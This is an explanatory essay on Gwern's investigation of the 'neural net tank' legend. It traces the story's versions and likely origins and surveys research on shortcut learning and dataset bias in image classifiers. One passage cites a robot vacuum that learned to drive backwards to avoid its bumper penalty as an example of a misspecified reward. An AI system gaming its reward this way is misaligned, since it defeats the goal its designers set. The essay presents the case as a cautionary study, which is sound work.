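# The Neural Net Tank Story: Gwern's Inquiry into an AI Legend and What It Says about Shortcut Learning

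## The tank story and Gwern's inquiry into it

The neural net tank story is a cautionary tale about machine learning. Researchers train a program to find tanks in photographs, and it passes its test perfectly, but it has learned to tell the photographs apart by the weather. Lecturers, textbook writers and journalists have told the story since at least the early 1990s, usually to warn that a program can get the right answers for a reason that has nothing to do with its task. Many of them add that it may not be true. The fullest investigation is Gwern Branwen's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011), which concludes that the story is an urban legend.

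### The standard telling

The two most complete versions of the story agree on nearly everything. They appear in *Neural Network Follies* (1998), by the programmer Neil Fraser, and *Magical Categories* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the dangers of advanced AI. In Fraser's version, set in the 1980s, the Pentagon wanted to make its tanks harder to attack. It planned to give each one a camera and a computer that would scan the surroundings and alert the crew to threats, such as an enemy tank behind a tree. Computers were bad at interpreting images, so the researchers turned to a neural network.

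They needed a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of several classes. The inputs were photographs and the classes were "tank" and "no tank". A neural network can do this without anyone writing down what a tank looks like. It passes pixel values through a web of simple units, and adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. The weights start out random, so the first answers are random too. Training consists of showing the network examples that people have already labelled and changing the weights when its answer differs from the label. In Fraser's telling, these changes are also random and continue until the answer is right. Practical methods are more efficient because they calculate which way to move each weight to reduce the error.

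The team took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on 50 of each until it labelled them all correctly, and set the other 100 aside. In Fraser's version, those 100 were kept in a vault.

Keeping half back was good practice. A network with enough weights can get 100 photographs right by memorising the answer for each one. A held-out test, which uses examples kept back from training, exposes this because a network that had only memorised answers would have to guess on new pictures. The probability of guessing 100 yes-or-no answers correctly is 1 in 2^100, or roughly one in 10^30. In the story the network got all 100 right, so the researchers had good reason to conclude, correctly, that it had found some real difference between the two piles of photographs.

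In Fraser's telling, the Pentagon then tested the network on its own photographs, and the network did no better than chance. Nobody could work out why for a long time, until someone noticed that the team had taken every tank picture on a cloudy day and every picture of plain forest on a sunny one. Fraser jokes that the military now owned a multi-million dollar computer that could tell whether it was sunny.

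The held-out test didn't reveal the problem because the photographs in the vault came from the same outings as the training photographs. Cloudy skies appeared with tanks in both sets, so a rule based only on the weather scored 100% on both. In the Pentagon's pictures the weather had no connection with the tanks, so the network, still sorting by weather, was right about half the time. Researchers now call such a cue a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the collected data but not where the system has to work. The flaw in the collection that creates it is called dataset bias, a systematic difference between the data and the world they are meant to represent.

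Fraser and Yudkowsky draw different lessons from the story. Fraser worries that nobody can look inside a trained network of any substantial size and see whether it relies on a shortcut. Yudkowsky thinks the story illustrates a basic problem in the whole field of AI.

### How the tale varies

Gwern's essay reproduces more than twenty versions, and the table below compares eight of them. The two oldest date from 1994. One is a message that Fernando Pereira, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, sent to RISKS Digest (1994), an electronic forum on the dangers of computer systems. Its readers were arguing about whether a bank could hide unlawful lending rules inside a neural network. Pereira replied that examining individual weights is no way to evaluate such a model, and that its developers should have to document how it behaves on held-out data. He added the tank story in brackets. The story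 fits his advice poorly, because in his version the held-out pictures had the same flaw as the training pictures.

In the same year Royston Goodacre, Mark Neal and Douglas Kell included the story in a tutorial on neural networks in chemical analysis, and credited it to the BBC television series *Horizon*. A lecturer at Rice University told it to computing students in 2002. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles used it in "Computing the Human" (2006), Gordon Rugg in *Using Statistics* (2007), and Blay Whitby in *Artificial Intelligence: A Beginner's Guide* (2012). In October 2017 Tomaso Poggio, who directed a centre for the study of intelligence at MIT, told it to the *New York Times* for an article about a program that its makers said could infer sexual orientation from faces.

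| Version | Setting | What the network had to tell apart | Accidental cue | How the mistake came out | Doubt about its truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira, 1994 | A US defence contractor | Scenes with and without tanks, some mostly hidden in vegetation | Average brightness of the image | Chance results on new images from the client | "Possibly apocryphal" |
| Goodacre and colleagues, 1994 | Forest scenes | Camouflaged tanks or none | Sun with tanks, overcast without | Failure on a new set of pictures | None |
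| Fraser, 1998 | The Pentagon, 1980s | Tanks behind trees or trees alone | Cloud with tanks, sun without | Random results on a new set that the Pentagon commissioned | "Might be apocryphal" |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | Operation Desert Storm, unmanned tanks | Friendly or enemy tanks | Flattering shots under blue sky against fuzzy spy photographs | In a trial with real tanks, the machines shot at nothing or at everything | None |
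| Hayles, 2006 | The army | Real tanks or plywood cutouts | Clouds or clear sky | Failure on a third set, with both kinds in one landscape | "Perhaps apocryphal" |
| Rugg, 2007 | NATO researchers | NATO or Warsaw Pact tanks | Sunny Arizona against grey winter steppe | A failed demonstration in front of the military | "Probably an urban legend" |
| Whitby, 2012 | An army range with sand dunes | Tank or no tank | Angle of the shadows, morning or afternoon | The network answered "tank" when a dune hid the tank completely | "Urban myth" |
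| Poggio, 2017 | The US Army | American or Russian tanks | Brightness, sunny day or cloudy day | Analysts realised later | The newspaper calls it a "parable" |

The tanks were photographed in sun in Goodacre's version and under cloud in Fraser's, but the point is the same. Other changes matter more. In the Rice lecture, the two sets of photographs came from entirely different sources, so weather was only one of many differences the network could have used to tell them apart. In Whitby's version, the flaw is revealed when the network correctly classifies a picture in which no part of the tank is visible.

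Some versions outside the table describe a different fault, overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training examples and so gets even held-out examples from the same collection wrong. An ordinary held-out test catches this. In Andrew Ilachinski's *Cellular Automata* (2001), the network learned every image in its database but did no better than chance on images from outside the training set. This version includes no successful held-out test in between, so the network may have just memorised its examples. Gwern complains that tellers often fail to distinguish overfitting from dataset bias.

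Five of the eight tellers in the table warn that the story may be untrue. Pereira also asked the forum whether anyone knew if it had happened. Fraser admitted the doubt but wrote that it "doesn't really matter", because the story illustrates the problem so well. Yudkowsky said it might or might not be fact. Not every retelling includes this warning. Linda Null and Julie Lobur's textbook *The Essentials of Computer Organization and Architecture*, first published in 2003, presents the project as something the US military really did. Its version has the same 200 photographs, the same suspicious Pentagon and nearly the same closing joke as Fraser's page, and probably derives from that page or a common source. According to Defense One's *Neural nets find niche* (2008), almost everyone working on neural networks had heard some version of the story by the summer of 2008.

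### The search for a source

Gwern Branwen is a pseudonymous essayist whose *Changelog* lists work on AI, statistics, online drug markets and experiments on himself. He began the tank essay as a favour to people who worried about AI. Yudkowsky had used the story as a warning, including in a book chapter on AI as a global risk, but he had only a secondary source and says in *Magical Categories* that he never tracked down an original. Gwern thought that such a useful example deserved a primary source, and perhaps more vivid details, but his first search failed.

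Other people also looked for the story's source. On the discussion site LessWrong, the post *Machine learning and unintended consequences* quotes the story from Yudkowsky's chapter, and its author recalls once finding the source online but being unable to find it again. A commenter suggested a military data collection made at Fort Carson in 1993, but another replied that the story was already in print in 1992. The programmer Jeff Kaufman also looked into the story's origin in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) and thought it "pretty likely" that someone had made it up to illustrate a common pitfall. On 1 October 2017, he added an update saying that a reader had found a 1964 paper by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall that looked as if it could describe the real project.

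The index of Gwern's site dates the essay to 2011, but most of what people now cite in it seems to be later. Gwern writes that he and several others failed for more than half a decade before he tried again more seriously. Several of the items he collected date from September and October 2017. On 30 October that year, Slate Star Codex's *Links 10/17* (2017), a list of recommended reading on a popular blog, reported that the story was probably an urban legend. On 31 December, José María Mateos (2017) posted the essay's abstract to a mailing list in nearly its present wording, so Gwern had reached his main conclusions by then.

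Gwern revised the essay in 2018 and 2019, adding many examples of real failures, some from papers written after 2017, and has made small additions since. Gwern usually works this way, and *About This Website* describes the site's ideal as stable, long-term essays that improve over time. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, oddly lists the essay as a report on an incident called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks".

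### The four claims

Gwern concludes that the story did not happen as people tell it. His summary says it "probably never happened", and his introduction calls it "definitely not real as usually told". He points out that nobody cites a source that leads back to the event and that the versions contradict one another on almost every detail. The story also resembles an urban legend, with a neat dramatic arc, a moral, a respected institution and no named witness. He suggests that it began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin says he asked at a talk in the 1960s, and argues that the research behind that talk had avoided the flaw in the story.

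Gwern thinks this exact failure, in which a network sorts pictures by overall brightness, has become unlikely. He is writing in 2017 about convolutional networks, the standard design for recognising images at the time. Engineers commonly even out the brightness of pictures before training, and train on copies that they have lightened or darkened. They also tend to start from a network that has already learned from a million or more varied photographs, and they have tools for seeing which parts of a picture drive the network's answer. He allows that the failure could still occur, but thinks it highly unlikely to get through a normal workflow and into a deployed system.

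Gwern's third claim is that dataset bias in general is real but exaggerated. He grants that a biased dataset surely produces a useless network now and then, and he lists actual or possible cases. But people routinely use image classifiers in settings quite unlike those the training data came from, with considerable success. He argues that if dataset bias regularly ruined deployed systems, people who warn about it could cite plenty of those systems and would not need a fiction from fifty years ago.

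Finally, Gwern argues that people should replace the tank story with true examples, especially of misspecified goals, where the reward or score does not match what the designer wants. Better data cannot fix this error, and a more capable system may only pursue the wrong goal more effectively. In one case he collects, a hobbyist connected a neural network to a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded it for speed and penalised it whenever a bumper registered a collision. The robot learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper on its rear. Gwern rejects keeping the tank story as a noble lie. He argues that discussions of AI risk already rely too much on fiction, and that a myth cannot show how common or serious dataset bias is. He also fears that the story breeds complacency because it makes neural networks seem like toys whose failures are funny and easy to spot.

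## Where the story came from, and whether it happened

### The case for a legend

Gwern first argues that the story has no known original source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reports that people who cite a source for it cite something fairly recent, often a 1992 text by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and that the story can't be traced further back. He thinks a true story would normally be easier to trace. For example, people often repeat that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, an early meeting on AI, expected one graduate student to solve computer vision in a summer. This badly distorts a real document, a 1955 proposal for ten people to study AI for two months and make a significant advance on one or more problems. Nobody has found a comparable source for the tank story.

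The lack of a source counts against the story, but not heavily, because people publish successes more readily than embarrassments, and a team that caught its mistake within a day would have had little reason to write it up. The stronger lesson is that if nearly everyone is repeating what someone else said, twenty versions of the story are no better evidence than the one they came from.

Gwern's next premise is that the versions contradict one another. Besides the weather and the make of tank, they disagree about whether the photographs came from satellites, aircraft or the ground, and whether the team found its mistake within hours or in front of an audience of officers. Most of these details must therefore be wrong, but something could still have happened, because people also garble real events when they retell them from memory. Gwern himself thinks that all the versions grew out of a question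 someone really asked at a talk, and if so, a real failure could have led to just as much variety.

He adds that the tale has the usual marks of an urban legend. People hear it in classes and at conferences, it picks up oddly specific details, and even tellers who are sure it is false can't resist passing it on. These features explain why the story spread, but a true story with a funny ending and a clear moral would spread the same way. No named person claims to have been on the team, and this mark bears most on whether the story is true.

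These premises support one of Gwern's two verdicts better than the other. They are strong evidence that the standard version, with its 200 photographs, perfect test and disappointed Pentagon, is "definitely not real as usually told." The quoted verdict "probably never happened" is worded more cautiously, but it is a broader claim if it means that no early network ever sorted tank pictures by the lighting. The premises show at most that this broader claim is likely.

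Jeff Kaufman had independently reached similar doubts in *Detecting Tanks*. He was suspicious of a story that lets its audience feel superior to the experts of the day. He argued that many people would have worked on such a project, yet none had come forward to say what happened. He also thought the events could have been only five to ten years old in 1992, so it seemed suspicious that even the earliest sources called the story a legend or possibly apocryphal. In 2017 he withdrew that estimate after learning from the 1964 paper by Kanal and Randall that people were working on the problem much earlier than he had thought. The earlier date makes the sources' doubts much weaker evidence against the story, since tellers would naturally be unsure about something thirty years old, whether or not it was real. It also makes the participants' silence less surprising.

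### The witnesses

Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, and his brother Stuart published the oldest printed version that Gwern found, in "What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do" (1992). They set it in the early days of the perceptron, a neural network from the late 1950s that learns by adjusting weights on its inputs. In their version, the army photographs the same woods with and without tanks. The network passes a test on photos held out of training, then fails on new pictures of those woods. The photos with tanks had been taken on a sunny day, and the network had learned to detect shadows instead of tanks.

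The brothers call this a "legend". Hubert tells the story in nearly the same words in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, from the same year, but, as Kaufman noticed, he leaves out the word "legend". Neither text gives a source, so there is no reason to think Dreyfus had learned anything new in between. He wanted to show that a network must share human common sense before it will generalise as people do, and an invented example would serve that argument just as well. The story is absent from the 1972 edition of the book, and a similar version appears in a BBC documentary broadcast in November 1991. Dreyfus's versions are good evidence of when the story became widely known, but no evidence that it happened.

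Marvin Minsky, a computer scientist and another prominent critic of perceptrons, told the story in a 2011 video. In his version, a perceptron at an American research institution learned to separate forest scenes with camouflaged tanks from scenes without them, and scored 100%. A few hours later the researchers found that the two rolls of film had been developed differently. One set of pictures was slightly darker, and the perceptron was measuring the total light. Minsky expressed no doubt about the story, but he named no person, institution or date.

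Minsky was far more specific about another perceptron, which belonged to a friend in Italy and could tell chorales by Bach from chorales by conservatory students. He looked through the scores and noticed that the notes in a bottom corner of the page differed between the two sets. His friend checked and found that the machine was using them. This account makes a tank perceptron that measured light more believable, because a named witness describes the same kind of failure, also in a perceptron, and says its owner confirmed it. It doesn't confirm that the tank perceptron existed, and Minsky may have heard the tank story second-hand in what was then a small field.

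The most important witness is Edward Fredkin, who worked on computer vision in the early 1960s and founded a company with many military customers. In a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, which Gwern quotes, Fredkin said that the story "comes from me". He wrote that about fifty years earlier he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where someone described training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and said it was obvious that the picture with the tanks was taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

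Fredkin did not say that anyone tested his suggestion. Gwern infers that nobody confirmed it, since Fredkin was well connected and would probably have heard if someone had, and mentioned it. The inference is reasonable, although the quoted passage is only a few sentences long.

Gwern treats the remark as a speculative question, but Fredkin says in the email that he could see the difference in weather. He was guessing only when he suggested that the network relied on it. If he remembered correctly, the pictures in a real tank experiment did have the flaw in the story, at least the pair shown in Los Angeles, though there is no proof that the flaw affected the result. But he was recalling a talk after half a century, and the finished story may have influenced his memory.

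### The Philco experiments

Gwern believes Fredkin was listening to Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs at the electronics company Philco in 1962 and 1963. Gwern says their 1964 paper, "Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis", resembles the tank story in some ways, including the number of images. The pictures were tiny, and the researchers reduced each one to pure black and white before classifying it.

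Kanal described the network in the foreword to a 1991 book. Each unit in the first layer took one of many overlapping patches of the picture as input and produced a yes-or-no output about a local feature. Further layers combined these outputs in weighted sums to produce a decision. The team calculated the weights statistically from the examples instead of adjusting them after each mistake.

Harley, Kanal and Randall explained the reasons for this kind of design in a 1968 paper, later reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). At a resolution of one foot, a patch of ground big enough for a tank contains 12 × 25 = 300 points. A rule that weighs each point separately needs 300 coefficients, and one that also takes pairs of points into account needs about 45,000. Nobody had enough pictures of enemy tanks to estimate that many. The team therefore divided the points into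 small groups, designed a simple classifier for each group, and fed the classifiers' decisions into a second layer.

Gwern found no mention of a failure in the 1964 paper, and Kanal remembered a success. In his account, the method worked so well that the Army agency paying for it classified the final reports, although the project had been open. The agency then diverted the promised funding to a group working on an optical method. Kanal was judging his own work, and an agency can classify a report before anyone discovers a flaw in it. Still, his is the only account from a member of a team Gwern connects with the story, and it contradicts the story's ending.

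The system's preprocessing also gives reason to doubt that it could have sorted pictures by brightness. Before reducing a picture to black and white, the team applied a Laplacian, which compares each point with its neighbours. A simple version multiplies the brightness of a point by four and subtracts the brightness of the points above, below, left and right. If the point has a brightness of 100 and its neighbours are all at 90, the result is 4 × 100 − 360 = 40. If every point in the picture is made brighter by 50, the centre rises to 150 and the neighbours to 140, and the result is again 4 × 150 − 560 = 40. The same amount added to every point always cancels, because it is added four times and subtracted four times.

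The team knew this, as Kanal and his colleagues wrote in a 1962 study cited by Gwern that the Laplacian "eliminates absolute brightness scale". But if stronger light doubled every value instead of adding the same amount to each, the result in the example would double to 80, and a fixed cut-off between black and white might then turn more points white.

The Laplacian also doesn't remove shadows, because it picks out their edges just as it picks out the edges of tanks. If a point and three of its neighbours have a brightness of 100 and the fourth neighbour lies in shadow at 40, the result is 400 − 340 = 60, whereas on evenly lit ground it would be 0. The Laplacian is therefore a good answer to Fredkin's suggestion and to Minsky's two rolls of film, but not to Dreyfus's version, in which the network learned to recognise woods with shadows.

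For shadows, Gwern has to rely on how the photographs look. He thinks the team took them under similar and possibly controlled lighting, from too low an altitude for clouds to get in the way. In his introduction, he goes further and says the researchers behind the story "could not have run into" the problem. He is more tentative later, when he writes that he finds parts of the 1964 paper hard to follow and that it isn't clear to him that the method could have relied on overall brightness.

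### From a remark to a legend

Gwern proposes seven steps by which Fredkin's remark could have become the story in Dreyfus's book. The table separates what is documented from what he has to assume.

| Step | What Gwern proposes | Documented | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Setting | Kanal and Randall present their tank work around 1960–63, with Fredkin in the audience | The Philco research, and Fredkin's memory of a talk about tanks | That it was the same work |
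| 2. Question | Fredkin asks whether the network has learned brightness | His email of 2013 | The exact date and place |
| 3. No answer | Nobody in the room can tell whether he is right | Nothing | The whole step |
| 4. Anecdote | Listeners repeat the point, and a possible flaw becomes an actual one | Nothing | The whole step |
| 5. Spread | Secrecy and lost funding keep the team from correcting the rumour | Kanal's account of the classified reports | That there was already a rumour to correct |
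| 6. Mutation | Tellers invent the missing details, such as how the army found out | The conflicting versions from the 1990s onwards | What people were saying before then |
| 7. Fixation | Dreyfus prints a version, which becomes the standard one | The texts of 1992, and later authors who cite them | How many tellers got the story from him |

The link between the talk Fredkin attended and the Philco team is the weakest part of this account. Fredkin named neither the speaker nor the company, and some of what he remembered fits Philco badly. He described a trained random net. In a perceptron of the period, engineers wired the light sensors to the next layer more or less at random and then trained the weights by correcting mistakes, whereas Kanal's team designed its first layer deliberately and calculated the weights. Fredkin also recalled an obvious difference in the weather, while Gwern judges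 that the Philco photographs had similar lighting. Perhaps Fredkin misremembered, or the team showed earlier pictures at the talk, but he may equally have been listening to somebody else.

Gwern's strongest technical evidence, the Laplacian, can rebut Fredkin's criticism only if the network he criticised was Philco's.

The fifth step also needs amending. Gwern says that secrecy and the loss of funding ended the team's progress entirely, which would explain why nobody corrected the rumour. But the 1968 paper in Agrawala deals with the same problem, detecting tanks and other small targets in aerial photographs, so its authors publicly defended their approach at least once later.

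Gwern has only two recollections from the later part of the period between the early 1960s and 1991. One reader remembers hearing about the tank failure from a lecturer in 1990. Another informant, Chris Brew, remembers a version from 1984 with pigeons in place of the neural network. If they are right, the story was already circulating and changing before Dreyfus published it, as Gwern's account requires. Neither recollection connects the story to Fredkin.

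### Other machines that looked for tanks

Gwern considers the objection that the Army had many such projects, so the story could have come from another one. He replies that other programmes would have led to further work, published reports and, after half a century, declassified files. He adds that early neural network researchers do not seem to have had a major interest in tanks, and that his searches mostly turned up papers about chemical mixing tanks.

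Such programmes did exist and left files. O'Connor (2023), in *Undercover Algorithm*, used declassified papers to reconstruct how the CIA's photographic interpretation centre investigated the perceptron between 1963 and 1966. Spy planes and satellites were bringing back more film than the centre's staff could examine, and it hoped machines could do the first sorting. A contract document from January 1966 lists some of the more promising systems under development elsewhere, including a Tactical Target Recognizer for the Army, an image computer for an Army mapping agency, a recognition device for the Air Force, and Minos II, which Stanford was developing for the Army's Fort Monmouth. According to the document, all the systems so far had "serious deficiencies" for operational use, but it doesn't specify them.

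The CIA's *Report on Perceptron ((Sanitized)and Conflex(Sanitized)) Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963) partly resembles the story. It includes a table of results in which a machine classified 59 out of 60 "tanks" correctly, but these were artificial shapes, not photographs. They may not have represented armoured vehicles, since a design paper in the same file lists storage tanks among its targets. That paper proposes to find an object by comparing each point with the brightness of a frame around it, then to reduce the object to a black silhouette on white. A classifier that receives only silhouettes cannot learn from the sky or overall brightness, although a shadow attached to an object could still change its outline.

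The most informative record is the CIA's *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), written by a contractor whose name is blacked out. The engineers wanted a machine that would recognise a target anywhere in the picture, whichever way it pointed. Their scanner swept a narrow slit across the photograph at different angles, and a set of filters turned the resulting signal into a list of numbers. A computer program then adjusted its weights after each mistake, much as a perceptron does, until it classified all the training examples correctly.

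In one experiment they trained the program on tanks and on backgrounds of natural terrain and other man-made objects, then tested it on pictures it had not seen. It classified 88.9% of the tanks and 61.4% of the backgrounds correctly, or 84.3% overall, well short of the perfect score in the story. These percentages imply that about 83% of the test samples were tanks, so a program that labeled every sample a tank would have scored almost as well overall.

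The engineers also turned a set of tank pictures to four different angles. The machine recognised 178 of 206 samples, with no significant difference between the angles. The engineers wanted this result, but it can't rule out a brightness shortcut. Turning a photograph does not change its brightness, so a machine that measured only brightness would have passed too.

They evidently knew that total light could give a pattern away. In a separate experiment with triangles, squares and other simple shapes, they gave all the shapes the same area so that the same amount of light would pass through each. They describe no such control for the tank photographs. They suspected another fault, "over-training", because they had made the program learn every example, including very poor ones.

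An appendix to the 1966 CIA report comes closer to the moral of the tank story. The engineers complained that each company seemed to choose test photographs that suited its own machine, "since good results promote any program". They wanted a shared film library with many examples of each target, in different surroundings and seasons and on film of varying quality. So people working on tank recognition were worrying about unrepresentative pictures decades before Dreyfus printed the story, but they didn't mention a machine that had learned the weather.

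None of these records describes a failure involving brightness or weather. Several describe attempts to remove brightness before classification. *Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation* (Duda and Munson, 1967) describes another at the Stanford Research Institute, where researchers studied ways to eliminate shades of grey from aerial photographs. These attempts make a pure brightness detector less likely in these programmes.

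Even so, Gwern's argument from silence is weaker than he presents it. He was wrong to suggest that the lack of records pointed to a lack of programmes, and nobody has yet compared the story with the tests and deficiencies of the systems on the 1966 list. The strength of the argument also depends on which version of the story is being considered. Someone should have written a report if, as in Fraser's version, the Pentagon commissioned new photographs and the network's answers to them were random. But the researchers in Minsky's version found their mistake within hours, so they would have had nothing to file.

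## How image classifiers learn shortcuts, and how common it is

### Which test exposes which fault

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned to tell them apart by position instead of shape.

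If the network had failed on new pictures in which the cue still matched the answer, the problem would have been overfitting, which an ordinary held-out test catches. Exposing a shortcut requires testing the network on pictures in which the cue no longer matches the answer.

Dataset bias is in the data itself, so people can look for it before training, for example by checking whether the tank photographs are darker than the rest. Distribution shift is a change between the training data and the data the system is used on, and people can detect it by comparing the two. In the story, the photographs were biased from the start, and the shift came when the Pentagon supplied its own photographs. A shift can also hurt a classifier that uses no shortcut. For example, a network that has learned the shape of one tank may miss a new model of tank.

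The weather in the tank story became a cue only because of how the team took its photographs. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the research, points out that other cues reflect real patterns in the world. Waterbirds spend more time near water than other birds do, so a network could learn to rely on the background even from a representative sample of bird photographs.

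Dennis Polis seems to confuse a shortcut with overfitting in his version of the tank story, in *God, Science and Mind* (2012). The system fails on the first photographs from outside the training set, and Polis blames the weather. But if those photographs came from the same days, a network that sorted by weather would have classified them correctly.

### A worked example

A simple numerical example shows how a network can pass a held-out test and then fail in the field. Each photograph has a label y, which is +1 if there is a tank and −1 if there isn't. The network receives two numbers, one for brightness and one for tank shape. Brightness, measured from the average, is 3y, so it is 3 for tank photographs and −3 for the others. Tank shape is only y, a weaker signal, because the tanks are partly hidden. The network multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and outputs "tank" if the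 total is above zero.

Both weights start at zero. The first step of a standard training method sets each weight in proportion to the average of y times the feature. For brightness this is y × 3y = 3, since y² is always 1, and for shape it is y × y = 1. With weights of 3 and 1, a held-out photograph from the same days scores 3 × 3y + 1 × y = 10y. The score always has the same sign as y, so every answer is correct. Further training on these photographs makes the weights larger but keeps them in the ratio 3 to 1, because every photograph changes the weights in the same direction.

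In the Pentagon's photographs, the weather is unrelated to the tanks. Half of them still have a brightness of 3y and score 10y. The other half have a brightness of −3y and score 3 × (−3y) + 1 × y = −8y, so the network misclassifies all of them. Accuracy is therefore 50%, as in the story. The network learned something about the shape of tanks, but brightness outweighs it.

If the team had photographed both kinds of scene in both kinds of weather, the average of y times brightness would be 0, because half the photographs would contribute 3 and half −3. The average of y times shape would still be 1. With a weight of 0 on brightness and 1 on shape, the network would give every photograph a score of y and classify it correctly in any weather.

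### Gwern's six reasons

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* gives six reasons why a modern network is unlikely to sort photographs by brightness alone. Each reason rules out only some of the cues a network could use.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it blocks | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness normalisation | Engineers rescale the pixel values to a standard average and spread | Overall brightness | Shadows, snow, the type of ground |
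| Data augmentation | The network also trains on copies that engineers have cropped, flipped, recoloured or darkened | Cues that these changes disturb | Cues that survive them, such as texture |
| Convolution | The network looks for small local patterns, especially edges | A plain average over the whole picture | Accidental cues that have edges |
| Large, varied datasets and pretraining | The network starts with features that help to recognise many kinds of object | Tricks that work for only a few classes | Cues in the smaller dataset used for the final task |
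| Visual diagnostics | Heat maps show which parts of a picture drive the answer | Cues in a place that looks wrong | Cues on the object or spread across the picture |
| Locating the object | The network must also mark where the tank is | Cues with no location, such as brightness | Cues next to the tank, such as its tracks |

Normalisation removes differences in brightness only if engineers rescale each picture by its own average. Many subtract the same numbers from every picture, which leaves a bright picture brighter than a dark one. Gwern's argument about convolution is stronger. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network's design would have kept it from learning where the stars and moons were. Gwern also cites a test by Henderson and Rothe, who made the heat-map tool Picasso. Covering the sky in a photograph of a tank didn't affect a standard image classifier, but covering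 the tank's treads did.

Together, the six reasons make a pure brightness detector very unlikely today. They are weaker evidence against a detector of shadows, as in Dreyfus's version, because shadows have edges and a location. The shortcuts researchers have documented mostly use cues from the last column of the table.

### Photographs

Gwern considers serious dataset bias uncommon, but one of his examples is very close to the tank story. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol. They photographed one box of specimens at a time, and each box held a single class. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, in different patterns on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a heat map showed that it was relying on the bubbles, not the insects. Dietterich advised randomising the order of the work even when nobody knows what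 might go wrong.

Pretraining didn't prevent a similar failure in a competition to classify fish. Gidi Shperber started with a pretrained network that solved the problem almost at once, but it failed on the organisers' test pictures. The boat in the photograph predicted the species. An ordinary check caught the mistake before anyone relied on the system, as Gwern says of most of his examples.

The best-known attempt to measure the problem is a 2011 paper by Torralba and Efros, which Gwern discusses. They showed that a simple classifier could often identify which dataset a photograph came from, and that a classifier trained to find cars in one dataset fell from 57% accuracy to 36% on another. Gwern takes an optimistic view of the results because no classifier's accuracy fell to near zero. That is fair, although the car classifier lost more than a third of its accuracy on the same kind of object.

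Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming test with modern networks and three huge collections of internet images. The network identified the right collection 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to browse labelled examples. The network reached only 76.8% without augmentation, so augmentation didn't hide the cue.

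Liu and He also trained networks on blurred, noisy or recoloured images. Accuracy stayed high, so they inferred that the network was using more than technical traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou dispute this in *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026). The collections contain images of different sizes, and resizing them all to one size leaves faint traces. When the researchers gave their networks meaningless computer-made textures that were originally 100 pixels square, the networks assigned about three-quarters or more of them to the collection in which that size is common. Networks trained only on the distortions from resizing reached 88% to 89% accuracy, better than networks trained on the images themselves. When the researchers grouped the images by content instead, the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time.

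The rebuttal is reassuring about the collections, which seem to differ less in content than the naming test suggested, but it also means the networks used a cue that almost nobody would think to look for. Neither paper shows that this cue harms ordinary classifiers, since a trace of the source becomes a shortcut only if it also predicts the answer, as it often does in hospital data.

### X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Ranking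 patients only by hospital, without using the X-rays, gave 0.861.

A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Overfitting doesn't explain the drop, because the network had never seen the held-out X-rays either. A second network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images.

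The shortcut inflated the joint network's score, but that network still did better in Indiana than the networks trained at only one of the two sites, which scored 0.725 and 0.756 there. These differences are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence of harm. The researchers assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each site, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sites. When 5% of patients at each site had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 at the training sites and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training sites and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

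Other researchers have found the same pattern. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals.

Even testing a network at a new hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes the drain as a typical shortcut for networks that diagnose the condition. Zech and colleagues warn that a network using it could miss the condition in new patients, who don't have a drain yet. The network might still score well at every hospital, since hospitals everywhere use drains.

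Researchers don't agree on what makes a cue illegitimate. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found four objections in the literature: that the cue is irrelevant to the task, that it fails on new data, that a person wouldn't use it, or that using it does harm. Gwern considers the second objection in the case of skin-cancer classifiers, which give higher cancer scores to moles that doctors have marked with purple ink. He argues that the ink may be useful if doctors keep marking worrying moles. This holds for a program that gives a second opinion, but not for one meant to find cancers that no doctor has noticed.

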